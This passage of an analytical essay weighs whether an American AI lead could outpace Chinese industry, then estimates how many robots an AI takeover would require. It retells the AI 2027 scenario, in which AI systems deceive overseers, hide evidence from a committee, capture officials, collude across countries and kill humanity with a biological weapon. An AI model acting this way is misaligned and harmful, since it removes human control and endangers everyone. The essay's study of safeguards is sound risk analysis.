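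The gap in computing power is larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at tenfold. This is one commentator's round figure, and it compares how much computing each country has, not how it is used. If the amount of AI a dollar buys doubles every eight months through better chips and algorithms, a developer on a fixed budget would need about 27 months to make up a tenfold gap. Chinese models are much less than 27 months behind American ones, perhaps because their makers raise their budgets every year and learn from American methods.

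Neither figure shows how long the United States would have AGI before China did. Seven months is a reasonable first guess, but anything from four months to two years seems possible.

The gap could widen once AI does most AI research. If AI systems made research five times faster, a seven-month lead would equal nearly three years of progress at today's pace. Computing power would also limit how many AI workers a country could run. With ten times as many chips as Chinese companies and equally good software, American companies could put ten times as many AI engineers to work on robots.

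Rivals could close a lead in AI by copying. Companies publish some models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Developers can also train a model on answers from one that a rival sells. Davidson points out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that merely announcing OpenAI's o1, with a graph of how it improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version, R1, about four months later.

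China could also narrow an American lead by stealing the weights of a leading model. When Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo whether this might happen, he called it "quite plausible", since the two countries hack each other constantly. But China would still need chips to run the model, and a country with a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the worse one, American computing power helps Chinese developers catch up with or even overtake their American rivals. Anthropic concludes that America's main task is to avoid squandering its lead.

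A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become much rarer after AI takes over the research, because no human researchers would be left to talk or spy. That may be true of research methods, but products sold around the world would be much harder to hide. Leaks would also become rarer only if the AI systems kept their owners' secrets.

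### What a head start is worth

Binder observes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Shorter leads are worth much less:

head-start advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The table shows how many times larger a country's output would be than that of an otherwise identical rival that started later.

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 20 months |
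|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 14 months | 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 24 months | 16 | 4 | 2.3 |

If output doubled every year, a seven-month lead wouldn't be enough for the United States to match China in electricity, cars or factory robots. China generates about 2.3 times as much electricity, so the United States would need a lead of about 14 months to draw level. Matching China's car production, which is three times as large, would take a lead of 19 months, and matching its fivefold advantage in factory robots would take one of 28 months.

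The table is also based on growth reaching full speed on the day AGI arrives. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output can take two to four years to double for the first time, even with machines running around the clock. At the average pace of that first doubling, a seven-month lead would give a country only 10 to 20% more electricity. Robots would multiply faster, so the lead would affect the size of the robot fleet sooner.

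### Growing faster from a smaller base

A country with better AI might also grow faster, and a lasting difference in growth rates can overcome a very large gap. If the larger economy starts R times as big, the smaller one catches up after

time to catch up = log2(R) ÷ (1/T_small − 1/T_large)

where each T is a doubling time. Suppose a country has a tenth of its rival's industry but doubles every 6 months while the rival doubles every 12. It catches up after 3.32 ÷ (1/6 − 1/12), or about 40 months. By then it has grown a hundredfold and its rival tenfold.

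The result is very sensitive to the difference in speed. In the next table, the larger country always doubles every 12 months.

| Smaller country's doubling time | Time to close a 2.3-fold gap | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| 9 months | 3 years 7 months | 10 years |
| 11 months | 13 years | over 36 years |

A small improvement in growth would therefore do little for the United States within a decade. Growing twice as fast would be enough, but only if the faster growth lasted. If, after seven months, China copied whatever had sped up American industry, a 2.3-fold gap would have shrunk only to about 1.5-fold.

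The United States would do better if China had no AGI for those seven months and barely grew. If American output doubled every 6 months from the start, it would grow 2.2-fold in that time and almost close the gap in electricity. But industry would have to grow much faster than in most of Binder's estimates, with no time lost in building the first robot factories.

### How better AI could speed up industry

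An industrial base that doubles every 6 months instead of every 12 gets about twice as much new equipment each year from the same factories. Binder thinks that production methods designed for machines would make the economy grow considerably faster than his estimates, and that AI systems would eventually invent better methods.

Better AI could help in four main ways. The times in the table are rough judgements of how long a rival with a large industrial base would take to get the same benefit if the leading country didn't sell it.

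| Use of AI | How it raises output | What a rival would have to copy | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing workers | fewer mistakes, and useful work from untrained people | the model, plus phones and headsets | months |
| Controlling robots | makes existing machines faster and able to do more jobs | the model, plus training data from similar robots | months to two years |
| Designing factories | more output from the same floor space and machines | layouts and methods, then the plants themselves | one to three years |
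| New technology | cheaper parts, or motors that need no rare earths | the product and the process for making it | one year to ten |

Software would spread fastest, and China would gain the most from it because it has the most machines and workers. A control system that raised every robot's output by half would add far more output in China than in any other country, even if it arrived there a year late.

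The leader could keep an advantage longest in products that are hard to make even with a finished example to study. Anyone can buy a robot and take it apart, but they can't tell from the gears how the manufacturer hardened them. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He imagines the United States having to rediscover everything ASML has learned before making more chips. An AI lead that produced several technologies like this would be worth more than one that produced many better factory layouts.

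### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Davidson asks whether a country could use a lead in AI to outgrow the rest of the world combined, without a war. The argument depends on growth that keeps getting faster as output rises. He illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Bigger countries grow faster. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another and takes a year to double. After that year it is three times as large as the smaller one, and six months later it is five times as large. Ordinary exponential growth would have left the ratio at two. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

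Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of winning. He thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Eight times a quarter is more than total world output, so he must have multiplied the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, not the American share.

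Davidson also notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP. But GDP includes services such as haircuts and legal advice, which don't help build robots. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together make about 30% of the world's cars, and China makes about a third. By that measure, neither side is close to half, and if bigger economies grow faster, China would have the advantage unless American AI were much better.

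Breaking off trade would also reduce output. Davidson imagines that output everywhere might at first fall to a third of its previous level, because no country can make everything it needs. If output then doubled every year, recovering would take about 19 months. He thinks a gradual break is more likely than a sudden one, and that a leader might accept slower growth for a while in return for lasting dominance.

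Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. AI needs factories, materials and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI that could run, say, German factories, so the robots would be in Germany and would build more robots nearby. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI.

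The American government could forbid such sales. A ban would reduce American companies' revenue and might push their customers to Chinese competitors, so Davidson thinks it would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls to keep AGI from authoritarian countries. These controls would matter most for China, because selling American AI to Chinese factories would speed up America's main industrial rival.

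American companies might still earn most of the profit from factories abroad, or even buy them. This would make Americans richer, but it wouldn't give the United States control of the machines in a crisis. A government can seize a foreign-owned robot factory on its own soil much more easily than the owner can move it.

Davidson also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. If it acquired $1 trillion of equipment and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, compared with roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He originally bet against such fast doubling, but later called it more plausible because an intelligence explosion in software could take AI well past AGI before the company started building. The example shows how fast growth must be for a lead in AI alone to overcome a small base within a year.

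A country that controlled solar power in space could eventually outproduce everyone on the ground, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought's *ForeWord* describes a November 2026 discussion of whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. But rockets and satellites come from factories on Earth, so a lead in space would help little in the first few doublings.

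### Does spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. He argues that they raise productivity slowly, as thousands of ordinary firms learn to use them, so a country benefits more from a large supply of competent engineers than from a few brilliant inventors.

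In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and much of science, but American firms did more to spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, and the United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

This history suggests that, in robotics, the United States could invent AGI and gain less from it than a country that used it in more factories. China seems the most likely candidate. The policy researcher Kyle Chan says in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the two countries have such different goals for AI that their competition is hard to call a race. The discussion describes energy and deployment as China's advantages and chips as its weakness.

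Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Chinese factories have fewer robots per worker than American ones, which fits his view. But China has far more robots in total, and a country can have the largest number of automated factories even if its average robot density is low.

AGI could also spread much faster than Ding's examples. Firms took decades to use electricity well because people had to redesign factories and learn new skills. Binder expects AI workers to be more like skilled employees who already know the job when they arrive. If he is right, a shortage of engineers would matter less, and a shortage of machines for the AI to use would matter more.

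Ding mainly addresses how a technology spreads inside a country, and Davidson how it spreads to rivals, but they disagree about what a leading country should do. Davidson's argument implies that the United States could gain by restricting access to its best AI, while Ding's implies that it gains by getting AI into as many firms as possible. Secrecy would make that harder, because a model used in factories across the United States is difficult to hide from China. The United States could try to sell AI widely at home and block it abroad, but it would have to avoid losing foreign factories it needs, such as Japan's gearbox plants.

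### Would an authoritarian government have an advantage?

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. A government that faces no elections could hold down consumption, approve factories quickly and ignore people who object to a mine or a power line.

Holding down consumption to reinvest more output could matter most. At Binder's doubling times, an economy that reinvested nearly everything would grow about 32-fold in five years, while one that reinvested half would grow eightfold. Building quickly matters less, because long construction times slow growth only modestly in Binder's model. According to the summary of Moorhouse's interview with him, output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

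Regulation would do far more damage if it stopped factories altogether. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* is about whether democratic institutions could cope with growth of 20 to 30% a year, or would prevent it. Doubling every year would mean much faster growth, at 100%. Binder doubts that a ban would last, but he expects that if the United States gave up robot factories and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

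China's record gives some support to the idea of an advantage. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) notes that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan, and that its firms compete with or dominate foreign ones in electric vehicles, drones and clean energy. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, traces China's strength to dense industrial networks that can grow quickly and absorb new technology. A country behind in AI would need that ability to absorb technology.

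China's size, high savings and long period of catching up could explain much of this without reference to its political system. Japan, a democracy, also caught up quickly by adopting foreign technology.

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that China's system is a handicap, and describe a vicious cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. Their argument is convincing for the present, when a factory needs customers who can afford its products. It would be weaker in an industrial explosion, because most of the output would be machines for other factories. An economy like China's, which already invests heavily and consumes little, would need to change less to make that shift.

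Bad investment would still be a problem, since officials who can order factories quickly may still order the wrong ones. AI might help them plan. A commenter on the Forethought episode expects very advanced AI to be good at the calculations now done through market prices, but worse at finding out what people want. That weakness would be serious in an economy that produces furniture and holidays, but less so in one that mostly produces excavators and power stations.

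An authoritarian government may also hold back because it fears protests by unemployed workers, or AI systems and companies that it can't control. A democracy that felt threatened could save more and build faster, as the United States did in the Second World War. The authoritarian advantage is therefore most plausible in the first few years, before a rival's growth has alarmed democratic voters into accepting the same sacrifices.

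## Would a large supply of robots make an AI takeover easier?

A large supply of robots would make an AI takeover a little easier to start and much harder to reverse. AI systems might gain power with few robots or none, by working through computers, money and human helpers. But they would still depend on people to repair power lines and make chips, and those people could refuse. Robots that could do this work would remove that check, and China's factories could make them available sooner.

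### Three uses for physical labour

An AI might need physical labour to gain power, to keep its computers and power plants running, or to survive with no people at all.

An AI may be able to gain power without robots. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, points out that he can earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit, and an AI could do the same. Taking power by open force would require a great many robots. China's armed forces, the largest in the world, have about two million active members. Factories could build that many humanoids in roughly a year at the rate that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. But a humanoid isn't equivalent to a soldier, and winning a war also takes heavy weapons.

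Keeping existing machines running takes relatively few workers. American electric utilities employ roughly 400,000 people and supply about 500 gigawatts on average. Data centres drawing 10 gigawatts would use 2% of that power, which corresponds to about 8,000 utility workers. The data centres themselves might need another 4,000. If one robot did the work of one and a half people, about 8,000 robots could replace them all. Companies have already shipped several times that many humanoids, but today's humanoids can't do the work. The estimate leaves out the people who drill for gas and make spare parts, so it applies to an AI operating for a few years with the equipment it already has.

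To survive without people, an AI would have to replace everyone who helps supply its chips, power and robots. Cotra guesses that the AI systems now in use depend on tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million, replacing them at the same ratio of robots to people would take 20 million robots. The world could have that many humanoids about four years after a surge in demand, if output reached 10 million a year within three years and then doubled annually.

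| Use of physical labour | Robots needed if nobody helps | Could people do it instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining power through persuasion, money or hacking | none | yes |
| Gaining power by open force | perhaps millions | yes, if an army took the AI's side |
| Running existing computers and power plants for a few years | about 8,000 | yes |
| Surviving and growing with no people | about 20 million | no |

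Any of these numbers could be several times too high or too low, but 8,000 and 20 million are so far apart that the difference between holding on and surviving alone would remain.

Only an AI that meant to kill everyone would have to reach the last row. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists four things it would need: the aim itself, control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, people who would help and keep quiet, and the ability to keep operating without humans. His team thought extinction would be very hard to cause, because people are numerous and widely scattered. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse.

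### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes its equipment, such as the chips it runs on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain everything.

Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could multiply for a while by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To keep multiplying once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build new power sources. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, and perhaps protect their equipment from solar storms.

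AI systems don't pass Cotra's test just by being able to run every power station. If everyone died while people were still doing that work, the AI might not manage to build and place enough robots before the grid went down. Cotra sees this as a strength of her definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

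In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagreed widely about when, if ever, AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years, and she adds in her newsletter that it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

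The number of robots explains little of this gap. Even if output grew at Denain and Rivière's more cautious rate until 2030 and then doubled every year, the fleet would pass 20 million within about six and a half years of the surge. A median of 50 years must therefore come mainly from doubts about when robots will be capable and durable enough, and about whether AI systems would know how to run everything.

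Lee's "never" comes partly from a comparison with birds. Engineers can build aeroplanes, but nobody is close to building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. The human body, which heals its own cuts, might be just as hard to copy. Kokotajlo makes the same comparison in his interview with 80,000 Hours but draws the opposite lesson, because people fly in planes even though planes still can't repair themselves after a century. His lesson seems more relevant to a takeover, since an AI would need machines that can do the work, whether or not they resemble people.

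Cotra also thinks AI systems might skip humanoids and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. If those machines came first, China's robot factories would hardly matter. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI could probably find a technology like this, but suspects it would take decades.

### How many people an AI would still need

Cotra asked Lee whether an AI population that could not yet manage alone could keep going by directing a thousand unskilled workers. Lee expected such an arrangement to become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, but he thought it would take tens of millions of workers. He pointed out that if a thousand workers were enough, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

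Cotra had meant a thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagreed, because the jobs left for people are spread over so many mines, forests and crawl spaces.

Some arithmetic supports Lee on this point. If 30 million people do the work today and robots took over 99% of it, 300,000 people would remain. Reaching 3,000 would mean automating 99.99%. That is even harder because the work is scattered across many sites. Ten thousand sites that each needed one person present at all hours would take about 36,000 people working 47-hour weeks.

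An AI could reduce the number of workers it needs by running fewer sites, stockpiling parts and not making products that only people want. A few hundred thousand workers seems a reasonable guess for an early robot economy. That is only the population of a medium-sized city, though still far too many workers for a handful of prisoners or traitors to replace.

### Know-how in chip plants

Lee fears that a chip industry without its staff would take decades to restart, and the same concern applies to an AI takeover. Much of what chip workers know isn't in any manual, such as which setting stops a particular fault on a particular machine.

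Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading textbooks and experimenting, badly at first. Lee wondered why it would be so profitable, since replacing the people saves only their wages if they aren't what slows a plant down. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained staff holds back new plants in America, and Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee thought the Taiwanese experts' unwritten knowledge might itself be the scarce resource.

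If Lee is right about that, companies are more likely to try to capture the knowledge, because whoever did so could build chip plants anywhere. His objection is stronger further up the supply chain. Collier asked who would bother to automate the thousands of small suppliers whose products a chip plant uses. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could learn an obscure job without anyone designing a machine for it.

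An AI that lost its human experts would also have some time to relearn their work. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, half would still be running after six and a half years. That might be enough time for systems much smarter than people. If relearning took decades, the AI would run out of chips first, so it would have a strong reason to keep the experts alive and working.

### Robots in AI 2027

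In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops a series of AI systems. Researchers find signs that one of them, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

Agent-5 gains power through politics. It becomes the adviser that senior officials consult for hours every day, trades favours and keeps worrying evidence from reaching the committee. It could attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug". The scenario describes that December as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

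In AI 2027's scenario, the robots come after the AI, and people build them willingly. The United States uses the AI to industrialise quickly, which its leaders already wanted to do. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues expanding.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that superintelligent AI, whatever its aims, would want machines that can act in the physical world. Companies and governments would want them too, to make money, repair roads and keep up with China. Investors who had earned their money back many times over would gladly fund more.

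This order of events depends on AI improving much faster than the physical world changes. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics who expect limits on both AI research and automation foresee decades of gradual change, with AI and industry advancing together. AI 2027 accepts that factories take time but rejects the limit on research, so its AI is far ahead of everyone before the robots arrive.

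The political part of the story is easier to doubt than the industrial part. According to the scenario, events would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. But ordinary lobbyists have rivals who are paid to expose them, and no lobbyist has ever captured a whole government. Agent-5's success depends on being far more useful than any human adviser, and on having no honest AI of similar ability to contradict it. If that is plausible, a shortage of robots would delay what the AI could do once it had control, but wouldn't prevent it from gaining control.

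### Does depending on people protect them?

Lee has long argued that it does. In a comment under his article in Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers that tries to build an army. It would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would require ports and runways first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make light weapons but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

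This is a good argument against a secret army, but it applies much less to AI 2027, where nobody has to hide the factories because the government ordered them. A worker who assembles humanoids for a warehouse company has nothing to report, even if an AI later uses those humanoids for something else.

Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he would keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. He admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree largely about whether profit and rivalry would overcome that discipline, and the current race to automate factories suggests that they might.

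An AI's dependence on human labour also protects people only if they can use it as leverage. Millions of workers could bring down a dictator by staying at home, yet most dictators survive for years because each worker needs the wage and fears being the only one to strike. An AI could pay well, and many of its workers might not know whom they worked for. Vermeer counts persuading people to help as something the AI would have to achieve, but companies routinely get people's help by hiring them, as when they need electricians.

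Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control could order some people to act against the rest, and would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That assumes the AI would never lose control. An AI that needed 300,000 skilled people would have to feed them, train their successors and trust them near its power supply, and every year they would have another chance to organise. An AI's need for human labour is weak protection against humans losing control, but it gives the AI a reason to keep people alive and gives people a way to fight back.

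A large supply of robots would make an AI takeover easier because the AI could get physical work done without relying on people, who might quit or go to the police. Ten thousand humanoids at today's average price cost about $300 million, while 10,000 full-time workers at $30 an hour cost about $600 million a year. An AI with enough money to buy the robots could instead hire the workers for about six months.

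### What Chinese mass production changes

China's factories mainly make robots available sooner. Chinese companies make about 20 times as many humanoids as everyone else combined, so the rest of the world would have to double its output a little over four times to replace theirs. At the pace in Binder's model of the early build-up, one doubling every five or six months, that would take about two years. It would probably take longer in practice, because factories take longer to build outside China.

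Two years could matter a great deal if people used the time to learn how to make AI safe, but much less if AI systems had already gained control by political means or if the software to run robots were still ten years away.

Low prices also spread robots widely. Machines in thousands of factories, shops and homes would be hard to recall if something went wrong. But they would also be in the wrong places for an AI that needed them at a power station, and some, such as child-sized robots that greet hotel guests, would be little use there.

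A captured fleet would begin to shrink as soon as its suppliers stopped helping. If robots lasted three years and their ages were evenly spread, half would be worn out after 18 months. Keeping 20 million in service would take nearly 7 million new ones a year, along with gearboxes, magnets and batteries from hundreds of firms. Walking robots also need frequent charging, so cutting the power to a building would stop those inside within hours.

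People who run those firms could therefore cut off parts to a hostile fleet, but only while the firms still needed people. China's suppliers and assemblers are clustered close together, which makes its robots cheap and may also make China the easiest place to automate the whole chain from magnet to finished machine. If that happened, this protection could disappear in China years before it did elsewhere.

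### Who would command the fleet?

A robot's owner normally gives it tasks and can switch it off. The maker may have more power, because it writes the software and can send updates to every robot of a given model. According to Counterpoint, Agibot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Anyone who controlled those two companies' updates could in principle affect most of those humanoids at once, wherever they were.

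A government can give orders to robot manufacturers in its territory, which is partly why American officials distrust Chinese robots. Security researchers have also documented serious flaws in networked robots, and a person or an AI system might use such flaws to break into the robots.

If one capable AI model in a data centre controlled a million robots for a thousand owners, the owners would make requests and the AI would decide how to carry them out. Kokotajlo warned 80,000 Hours that one to five companies might each run millions of copies of one to three leading models, so that about ten minds would make almost every decision. A fleet controlled by many unrelated systems would be much harder to turn against people than a larger fleet controlled by one.

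Readers of Understanding AI proposed two rules to keep people in charge. One would allow only on-site operators to control repair robots, with at most ten robots each and no control over the internet. Robots working 140 hours a week would require three shifts, so ten robots doing the work of 15 people would still need three operators. Owners would lose about a fifth of their labour savings, which they could probably afford.

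Another reader objected that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, while anyone can see whether it has dexterous hands. He would ban dexterous robots so that computers still needed people to maintain them. This would be easier to enforce, but it would give up most of what robots could do for the economy. The operator rule seems better for power stations and chip plants, because there are few enough of them to inspect properly.

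### Robot counts as a warning sign

Total robot production would be a poor warning sign because most of the robots counted are vacuum cleaners and drones. Lee prefers to watch humanoids as an early warning. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. If they instead bought more and more humanoids and put them straight into ordinary jobs, he would take that as a sign that machines could eventually do everything.

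Cotra would track the work that goes into producing AI. In the debate, Cotra and Lee discussed a research project to map all the steps in that work, from mines to chip plants, and record what people and machines do at each one. Researchers could then estimate how many people AI systems need and track that number over time.

Her measure is better because it would register a chip plant that automated without buying humanoids, and would be unaffected by a million humanoids bought for show. But nobody has made the map, and companies may not want to share the details. A simpler indicator would be the longest time any power station or chip plant has run with nobody going inside. A week would be interesting, and a year that included major repairs would be alarming.

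Even a good measure might be hard to interpret as AI nears self-sufficiency. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could replace them. She also says developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before adding safeguards. In AI 2027, people lose control before the robot build-up begins, so a warning based on the build-up would come too late.

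### If one country holds back

If American companies made fewer humanoids, the number in the world would barely change, since they make so few already. Chinese companies could reduce it a lot at first by holding back, but other countries could catch up within several years if they wanted to.

Kokotajlo thinks a country that stopped while its rival raced ahead would risk its own existence. He told 80,000 Hours that he would rather see a deal that each side could check. His group has run many war games with players acting as governments, companies and AI systems, and in most of them the leaders want an agreement but don't trust one another to keep it. Enforcing an agreement today would mean closing data centres and sending inspectors to confirm that the chips were switched off. He wants more research on devices that could show what chips are being used for.

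Robots would be easier to count than chips, because making them requires large factories with heavy deliveries. But counting them wouldn't reveal which AI controlled them, so a limit on robots would work best alongside rules for data centres.

Rivalry between the United States and China might not stop their AI systems from cooperating either. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a world around 2030 in which China has five times as many robots and five times as much energy as the United States, but only a fifth of the capital and computing power. An American AI in that world would have more chips to run on but fewer robots to use than a Chinese one. In *AI 2027*, the two countries' AI systems secretly agree to support each other against the humans. If real systems could do that, having few robots of its own would do little to protect a country.

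A country can still protect itself by making sure people can run its power stations and disconnect its data centres by hand. It can do this even if its rivals don't, and it would cost far less than giving up robots. This would matter most in the United States, whose companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power in the scenario, because an AI that had captured every robot in China would still need most of that computing power.
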